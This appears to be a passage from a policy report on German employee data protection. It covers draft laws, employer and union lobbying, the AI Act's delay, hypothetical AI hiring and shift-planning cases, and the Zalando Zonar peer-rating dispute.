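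Section 26 of the DGB draft forbids linking data from work equipment connected to company systems to the person who uses the equipment. In a warehouse, managers could see that one aisle was falling behind, but not who was working slowly there. Workers who have to carry a device all the time could interrupt its recording for personal reasons without penalty. The section is clear and strict, but it would also stop a trainer from using scanner data to find out which newcomer keeps putting goods in the wrong compartment, even if the newcomer wanted the help.

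The result under the ministry draft depends on section 18(3), which defines monitoring as the targeted observation of people or objects. This seems to cover a scanner, which observes objects, but it would also cover every supermarket till. Courts would probably read the definition more narrowly, and Amazon would argue that it tracks stock and does not observe anyone.

If that argument succeeded, the ban in section 19(3) would not apply. The employer could declare from the start that it was collecting scans both for logistics and for rating staff. Section 24(5) would not prevent this, because it covers only data collected for a different purpose. The employer would still have to show that its interests considerably outweighed the workers', which is harder than under the GDPR, but a court would again weigh the interests in a single case. One sentence stating that records of individual work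 steps count as monitoring would have closed this gap.

### The employers' objections

The Bavarian business association vbw opposes any separate employee data protection law. Its entry in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister, *Verhinderung eines eigenständigen Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetzes* (2024) ("Prevention of a separate employee data protection law"), argues that such a law is superfluous because the GDPR and the BDSG already protect employees sufficiently. vbw kept this wording when it updated the entry in May 2026, a year after the Federal Labour Court had rejected the general clause of the BDSG's main section on employee data.

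vbw is right that employees are not without protection. But vbw's own guide for employers explains the current law with the help of court judgments and the authorities' interpretations, and the latest edition had to take in a new European ruling on works agreements. Companies with a legal department can manage this, while a small firm that wants to know whether it may record its drivers' routes would find a statute easier to use. A new law would need interpreting as well, as the definition of monitoring shows.

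Bitkom, the digital industry's association, called the planned fields of regulation understandable and worthwhile in its *BMI & BMAS Eckpunktepapier Beschäftigtendatenschutz* (2023). But Bitkom (2025) found the finished draft too strict and bureaucratic in many areas, particularly on necessity, changes of purpose, monitoring and AI.

One of its complaints concerns the employer's "legitimate interest". Section 3 of the ministry draft reverses the GDPR's test by requiring the employer's interests to outweigh the worker's. If the two are equal, the worker wins under the draft, whereas the employer wins under the GDPR. This gives a union reason to support the bill, given how much workers depend on their employer, but it adds risk to every new tool for a software company.

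The argument about bureaucracy is harder to judge. The ministries estimated the cost to business at just under 4 million euros a year, plus a one-off 3.5 million, which is tiny for the whole German economy. But the estimate covers only duties to inform employees, and it assumes that few people will use their rights. It allows about 9,000 hours a year for employees to challenge decisions based on profiling, at 35 minutes each, or roughly 15,000 challenges among more than 40 million employees. It also leaves out what a company would lose by switching off a useful system. Bitkom is probably right that the true cost would be higher, but that doesn't mean it would be excessive.

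The call-centre association CCV has a narrower concern and has long supported legislation that takes account of its industry. In Lobbyregister's *Für einen branchengerechten Beschäftigtendatenschutz* (2024), it argues that an agent's spoken words are the service itself, so companies must be able to check their quality. Under the ministry draft, a supervisor could still listen to a sample of calls for training. The draft would rule out software that rates an agent's mood, and probably software that scores every call. The DGB draft would be a bigger problem for the industry because its section 23 forbids audio monitoring unless the employer has important reasons and no alternative.

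In Lobbyregister's *Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetz* (2024), the insurers' association GDV asks that employers remain able to take out insurance for employees who consent. The ministry draft would allow this where the insurance benefits the employee. Permission would be less certain under the DGB's rule that even voluntary processing must be necessary.

Supporters also argue that data protection and business use of data are compatible. Teebken and Hess, of the Bavarian research institute bidt, argue that balanced protection strengthens employees' trust and is a key to success in a data-driven economy. This is plausible for voluntary tools, such as a program that suggests training courses, but the argument is weaker for a warehouse, where workers must use the scanner whether they trust it or not.

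Both drafts face the difficulty that EU law may not allow an absolute ban on permanent performance control. In Breyer (2016), decided under the directive that preceded the GDPR, the European Court of Justice held that a member state may not rule out the weighing of interests for a whole category of data. Article 88 of the GDPR gives states extra freedom in employment, but it is unsettled whether this is enough for such a ban. The DGB draft is also weak in its general clause, section 9(1), which largely repeats section 26 BDSG. The DGB published the draft a year before the judgment in C-34/21. The draft's detailed rules on monitoring would have a better chance of surviving in court.

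### What became of the bill

The ministry draft was less than a month old when the governing coalition broke up on 6 November 2024. The cabinet had not yet adopted it, and it never reached the Bundestag.

The new government took up the subject again in 2025. In a letter of 18 August to interior minister Alexander Dobrindt, *Gesetzentwurf zum Beschäftigtendatenschutz* (2025), vbw restated its opposition and wrote that the labour ministry had put a bill into early coordination, a stage before ministries formally consult each other on a text. Nine days later, another lobbying statement went to the interior, labour and digital ministries and to members of the Bundestag (Lobbyregister, 2025).

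Since then, the public record has contained more lobbying than legislation. The delivery company Lieferando updated its entry, Lobbyregister's *Modernisierung des Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetzes* (2024), on 25 June 2026. It wants rules that suit data-driven businesses. The insurers updated theirs five days later. Such updates can be routine, but they suggest companies still consider a law possible. There is no sign that the cabinet has adopted a bill.

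The unions are also still calling for a law. In May 2026 the DGB's congress adopted *Antrag B06*, a motion committing the confederation and its member unions, including ver.di, to defending and extending employees' rights to protection and a say at work. But such a broad commitment puts little pressure on a ministry that has to win over its coalition partner and the employers. A short bill limited to monitoring and evidence might have a better chance than another attempt to regulate everything from job interviews to birthday lists.

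### Proposed changes to the GDPR

While Germany debates additions to the GDPR, the European Commission wants to loosen it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, among other changes, letting companies refuse or charge for a request for access to personal data if the person is abusing the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A 2026 study by the European Trade Union Institute, a research body close to the unions, concludes that the proposed changes would weaken workers' access to their data. These proposals are separate from the amendment to the EU's AI Act that has been in force since July 2026.

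The Commission is responding to a real problem. Some employees request all their data mainly to put pressure on an employer in severance talks, and answering can take days of work. But workers often have good reason to ask during a dispute, because that is when they need to know what the employer has recorded. If an Amazon worker requested data to contest a poor rating, the company could object that the request was about the rating and not about data protection.

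A German statute might soften the effect. Section 26 of the ministry draft would have given workers a separate right to see the data behind a profile, its result and the weighting of its main criteria. Whether such a right could go further than a narrowed GDPR would depend on the final European text and on how much freedom the courts allow under Article 88.

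## Software that selects, rates and schedules staff

Some programs recommend what an employer should do next, whereas a warehouse scanner records work already done. These programs can suggest which applicant to invite, whom to promote or who should work on Saturday, and one personnel system can do several of these things. Christl's study for Cracked Labs has sections on predicting performance, suitability and resignations, and on planning staff numbers and shifts.

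Selection by AI still seems fairly rare in Germany. DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) reports on a survey of works councils in 2,600 companies by the industrial union IG Metall, in which 18% named AI-supported selection of applicants. That share must refer only to workplaces that have AI, because 64% named text generation while only 27% of all the workplaces use AI. AI-supported selection is therefore used in about one workplace in twenty. Use in services also seems limited, according to HPR's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), slides from a conference of Berlin's public-sector staff representatives. In April 2024, 51% of larger service companies in fields suited to AI had at least one application running, but relatively few used AI in personnel departments.

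### What ver.di asks of AI

ver.di published ethical guidelines for AI in 2020. Their thirteen headings include freedom from discrimination, explainability, data quality, health, and employees' room to make their own decisions. These are qualities that any AI system should have, and no heading names hiring, rating or scheduling. Works councils and union negotiators have to apply them to a particular tool.

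The union's first positions, from 2018 and 2019, deal more with procedure. ver.di wants employers to involve employees and their representatives as early as possible, and to assess the health hazards whenever they introduce AI. Nadine Müller, who heads the union's department for innovation and good work, argues in *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) als Herausforderung für die Mitbestimmung* (2023) that AI's effects depend less on the technology itself than on how a company organises work, sets performance targets and manages its staff.

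Works council members seem to want more power over AI as well. In ver.di's 2019 Innovationsbarometer, a survey of council members, they called for stronger co-determination rights and for more information and advice. In a newer ver.di survey of more than 13,000 people in information and communications technology, reported by the DGB, 52.6% said intelligent systems were increasing the monitoring of their work, and only 5% had substantial influence over how AI was introduced at their workplace. The sample may be skewed, as in UNI Global Union's Amazon survey, and the industry uses far more AI than most. The 5% figure also covers only personal influence, so it does not show how much the respondents' works councils achieved.

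### Ranking 200 applicants

In a hypothetical case, a retail company's head office with 600 employees advertises a management traineeship and receives 200 applications. Software compares each CV with those of earlier trainees whom the company rated well, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter the top 20. The other 180 receive a rejection the same evening.

The score measures how much an applicant resembles people the company has already chosen. If most of them worked without interruption, a two-year gap lowers the score, and women who took parental leave lose points even if the program has no data on anyone's sex. The recruiter never reads the application of a good candidate ranked 60th. With a complex model, the employer may be unable to explain why one person ranked 20th and another 21st. ver.di's guidelines on discrimination, data quality and explainability apply to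 such a tool.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. The 180 rejections fall under it. Such decisions are allowed if a statute permits them, the applicant explicitly consents, or automation is necessary for entering into a contract. The company could hardly claim necessity, since one recruiter can read 200 CVs in a few days. With 20,000 applications it would have a better argument, but applicants could still demand that a person review the result.

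An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter click "approve". Müller uses a three-level scale from the German government's Data Ethics Commission. A decision is "algorithm-based" if a person uses the computed result as one input among others, "algorithm-driven" if the result largely steers that person, and "algorithm-determined" if no person decides at all. The wording of Article 22 fits only algorithm-determined decisions. But in December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it. The same reasoning would probably apply to a recruiter who invites only people on the computer's list. It would not apply to one who reads every application and treats the score as a hint, but a rejected applicant cannot see how the recruiter used the score.

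The works council can see more, because section 99 of the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to show it the applicants' documents and obtain its consent before hiring someone. Under section 95, guidelines for selecting staff also need its agreement, and since 2021 this has expressly included guidelines that AI helps to draw up. In a workplace with more than 500 employees, the council can also demand such guidelines. It could insist that the program ignore gaps in CVs, or that a recruiter read a random sample of the low-ranked applications. But the council represents the people who already work there, so it may care more about promoting internal candidates than about fairness to 180 outside applicants.

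A council that wants to examine the program can call in an expert. Since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary when the council has to assess AI, so the council and the employer only have to agree on the person and the fee. Müller criticises the 2021 reform for stopping there. ver.di wants a binding right to a say throughout the process of planning, introducing and changing a system. The demand makes sense for software that its maker retrains every few months, because the council may have agreed to a version that has since been replaced.

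Without a works council, nobody inside the company has to approve the selection criteria. A rejected applicant can ask for information under the GDPR or sue for discrimination. But a discrimination claim requires some initial evidence, and a standard rejection letter contains none. ver.di can advise members, but few applicants will suspect that a program rejected them.

Under the ministries' 2024 draft employee data law, the ranking would count as profiling, so the company would have to justify it and applicants could demand a review. If the AI ban in the DGB's draft law also covers applicants, it would probably rule out the tool altogether.

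### The AI Act and its delay

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters or evaluates applicants as high-risk. The maker will have to manage risks such as bias, check the quality of the training data and design the system so that people can oversee it. The employer will have to assign that oversight to someone competent, keep the system's logs and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants seriously affected by a decision will be able to ask what part the system played. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

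These duties were due to start in August 2026. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for software used in employment, so the company in the example could run its ranking until then without meeting them. The GDPR and the works council's rights apply in the meantime.

The delay does not affect the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, which has applied since February 2025. An employer may not use software that infers enthusiasm or nervousness from an applicant's face or voice in a video interview. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, so it does not cover a program that judges the tone of a written application.

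Müller also warned in 2023 that technical standards, over which unions have hardly any influence, would settle many details. The Act lets member states protect workers further, and the DGB and its member unions, including ver.di, expect Germany to use this option in its implementing law. The DGB itself wants a statutory ban on AI predictions of the performance of individuals or groups.

### Zonar at Zalando

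Zonar, which the online fashion retailer Zalando used in its Berlin offices, is a well-documented example of staff-rating software. Employees assessed one another, and Zalando then classed each person as a low, good or top performer. Thomasson (2019) reported for Reuters, in *Zalando defends system of ranking staff like online products*, that these ratings counted in appraisals and in decisions on promotions and pay.

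The main study is *Ratings als arbeitspolitisches Konfliktfeld* (2020), which the sociologists Staab and Geschke wrote for the Hans Böckler Foundation. They analysed training material, consulted legal experts, interviewed ten employees for about an hour each and held two group discussions, with five and eight participants.

In their account, employees nominated colleagues to assess them, and the supervisor approved or changed the list. Each assessor spent one to three hours per colleague writing comments and awarding up to five stars. The supervisor summarized this material in a report, and a committee made the final classification. One interviewee had heard that the committee spent about six minutes on each person.

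Employees soon learned to nominate people who liked them and to rate everyone slightly too highly. Zalando responded by requiring as many weaknesses as strengths in each assessment. Interviewees described supervisors pressing them for concrete criticism of colleagues, and one compared it to the Stasi, the East German secret police. Staab and Geschke found more stress, competition and mistrust, and concluded that Zonar served to hold down wages. The ten interviews are good evidence of how the pressure felt to these employees, but they cannot establish how the system affected Zalando's pay structure.

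Zalando objected in *Our Statement on the Hans Böckler Foundation Study* (2019) that the study's ten interviews covered 0.2% of the 5,000 employees eligible for Zonar. It left out the group discussions, although including them would not have made the study representative. The researchers had asked management for interviews, but Zalando declined because it considered the study biased from the start. Zalando also cited a staff survey in which 67% said they would recommend it as an employer, but those employees could still dislike its rating system.

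The Berlin data protection authority (BlnBDI) then investigated. Staab and Geschke had written that an algorithm turned the ratings into individual scores, but the authority found no proof of this. According to its *Abschlussvermerk zu „ZONAR“, dem 360-Grad Feedbacktool von Zalando* (2020), managers proposed the classifications and committees decided them. On that finding, Article 22 would not have applied to Zonar. The finding also weakens the study's description of Zonar as algorithmic management, but not the complaints about pressure, since being judged by colleagues is stressful whether or not an algorithm calculates the scores.

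The authority shared that concern. It wanted to prevent a constant feeling of surveillance among people whose colleagues might later assess them, and it had Zalando change the procedure:

- Employees gained a veto over assessors if they and their supervisor could not agree.
- The recommended number of assessors fell from eight to three.
- Zalando kept individual assessments only from the latest cycle, though the final result could stay in the personnel file.
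- Employees could read their assessments once the cycle had ended, except those written by their subordinates.

Zalando had already dropped the points scale because the company found it of little use. In December 2020 the authority declared the revised procedure lawful and noted that it had received no complaints. It also found that no one had so far suffered negative consequences for refusing to take part. Staab and Geschke, by contrast, describe complete refusals that ended in a resignation or an expected departure. Both accounts may be accurate if the refusals led to conflict with a supervisor but no formal penalty.

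ver.di comes into the dispute mainly through a claim by its opponent. Zalando said that its works councils had co-determined Zonar "and therefore also" ver.di. That does not follow, since the two are legally separate. In court, Zalando produced resolutions from 2016 and 2017 in which the works council of its logistics subsidiary, based in Erfurt, had agreed to Zonar. On the strength of these, the Hamburg Higher Regional Court barred the researchers from repeating that they had found no sign of co-determination by works councils.

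But the study covered the Berlin offices, where for a long time the parent company had only a works council under European company law, with weaker rights than a German one. Section 94 of the Works Constitution Act makes general principles for assessing staff subject to a German works council's agreement. Such a council could have used this right to demand the veto and the smaller number of assessors before Zonar started, so that employees did not have to wait for a study, a press scandal and a regulator.

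### A shop's shift planner

A second hypothetical example is a clothes shop with 12 employees. Its planning software forecasts sales from past takings, the calendar and the weather, and allows one hour of work for every 180 euros of forecast sales. For a normal Saturday, it forecasts 9,000 euros and plans 50 hours. On Thursday the weather forecast changes to rain, so the software lowers its sales forecast to 7,200 euros, cuts the plan to 40 hours and takes two people off the rota.

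Those two lose a shift they had arranged childcare for, and the rest have to unpack the same delivery with fewer people. A forecast that is too low can also appear correct, because if customers leave when the queue is too long, takings fall and the program plans even fewer hours for the next rainy Saturday. ver.di's demand for a hazard assessment fits this case well, since short notice and thin staffing both put strain on workers.

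Section 87(1) no. 2 of the Works Constitution Act would give a works council a strong right to co-determine when working hours begin and end and how they are spread over the week. The shop could not change the rota without the council's agreement, and a works agreement could fix rotas two weeks ahead or make later changes voluntary. The council would also have a say because the planner can monitor named employees. But it generally cannot use its right over working time to make the employer schedule more people, so the 180-euro formula could remain.

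The shop is large enough to elect a works council, but it is so small that it probably has none. Without one, its employees have to rely on general limits, such as eleven hours' rest between shifts. Employees who work on call may refuse a shift if the employer announces it less than four days ahead. For everyone else, the employer must exercise "reasonable discretion", but hardly anyone goes to court over having to work one Saturday.

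The newer rules on automation would change little. One altered shift is probably not serious enough to fall under Article 22, though a lasting loss of hours and pay might be. Under the AI Act, the planner would be high-risk if it gave the best shifts to the strongest sellers, because it would then allocate work by individual behaviour. The high-risk duties would probably not apply to a planner that uses only sales forecasts and availability. The draft laws' rules on profiling would apply only if the planner evaluated individuals.

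### The employers' case

Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm that advises employers, rates the efficiency gains from AI as "very high" in recruiting and "high" in planning shifts and holidays, especially in large companies. It cites the fast analysis of large amounts of data and bots that answer applicants at any hour. The ratings are not measurements, but the gain in speed is plausible.

Consistency is a better argument for such software. A program can apply the same criteria to every CV, while a tired recruiter may judge the 200th more harshly than the first. An employer can also test a program by removing the gap from a CV and running it again, whereas a recruiter would remember the first version. A scheduling program can weigh the wishes of 12 people at once, while a busy manager may give the popular shifts to whoever asks first.

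ver.di does not reject such uses in principle. Its reply is that employees should help set the aims and test the system before it affects anyone. HPR's slides include Müller's presentation of KIDD, a project under the federal labour ministry in which a panel of up to 15 people with different backgrounds examines a planned system for discrimination. The presentation says that such a panel finds about 80% of an AI's problems. That figure is hard to check, because nobody knows the total, but a panel could well have asked about parental leave before the ranking tool rejected anyone.

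Müller also gives an example of AI that staff welcomed. At the insurer Ergo, a bot reads medical reports for long-term care insurance and passes unclear cases to employees. One clerk said it made the work easier and more interesting. Her department had not shrunk, and management had promised not to cut jobs. The bot sorts documents and does not rate the clerk, which probably made it easier to accept.

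### AI in collective agreements

ver.di has a collective agreement with Ergo on a "social framework" for such changes, while the works council negotiated a separate procedure for introducing AI. This follows the usual division of labour between union and council. ver.di's outline for agreements on digitalisation and AI includes training, working time, health and job security, but has no separate heading for selecting applicants or rating staff.

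The union's most specific AI agreement covers film and television. In February 2025 ver.di and the actors' union BFFS agreed terms on generative AI with the producers' association Produktionsallianz. According to HPR's slides, producers must be open about their use of AI, and rules on consent and payment are meant to stop them from using digital replicas of actors without the actors' involvement. According to the announcement, this is probably Germany's first collective agreement on AI, and it does not solve every problem.

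The actors' terms would be hard to transfer to a shop or a warehouse. An actor can refuse consent because the production needs that actor's face, but an employer can replace a shop assistant who objects to shift-planning software. For retail, a fixed notice period for rotas, with extra pay for changes made after the deadline, would be more useful than a right to consent.
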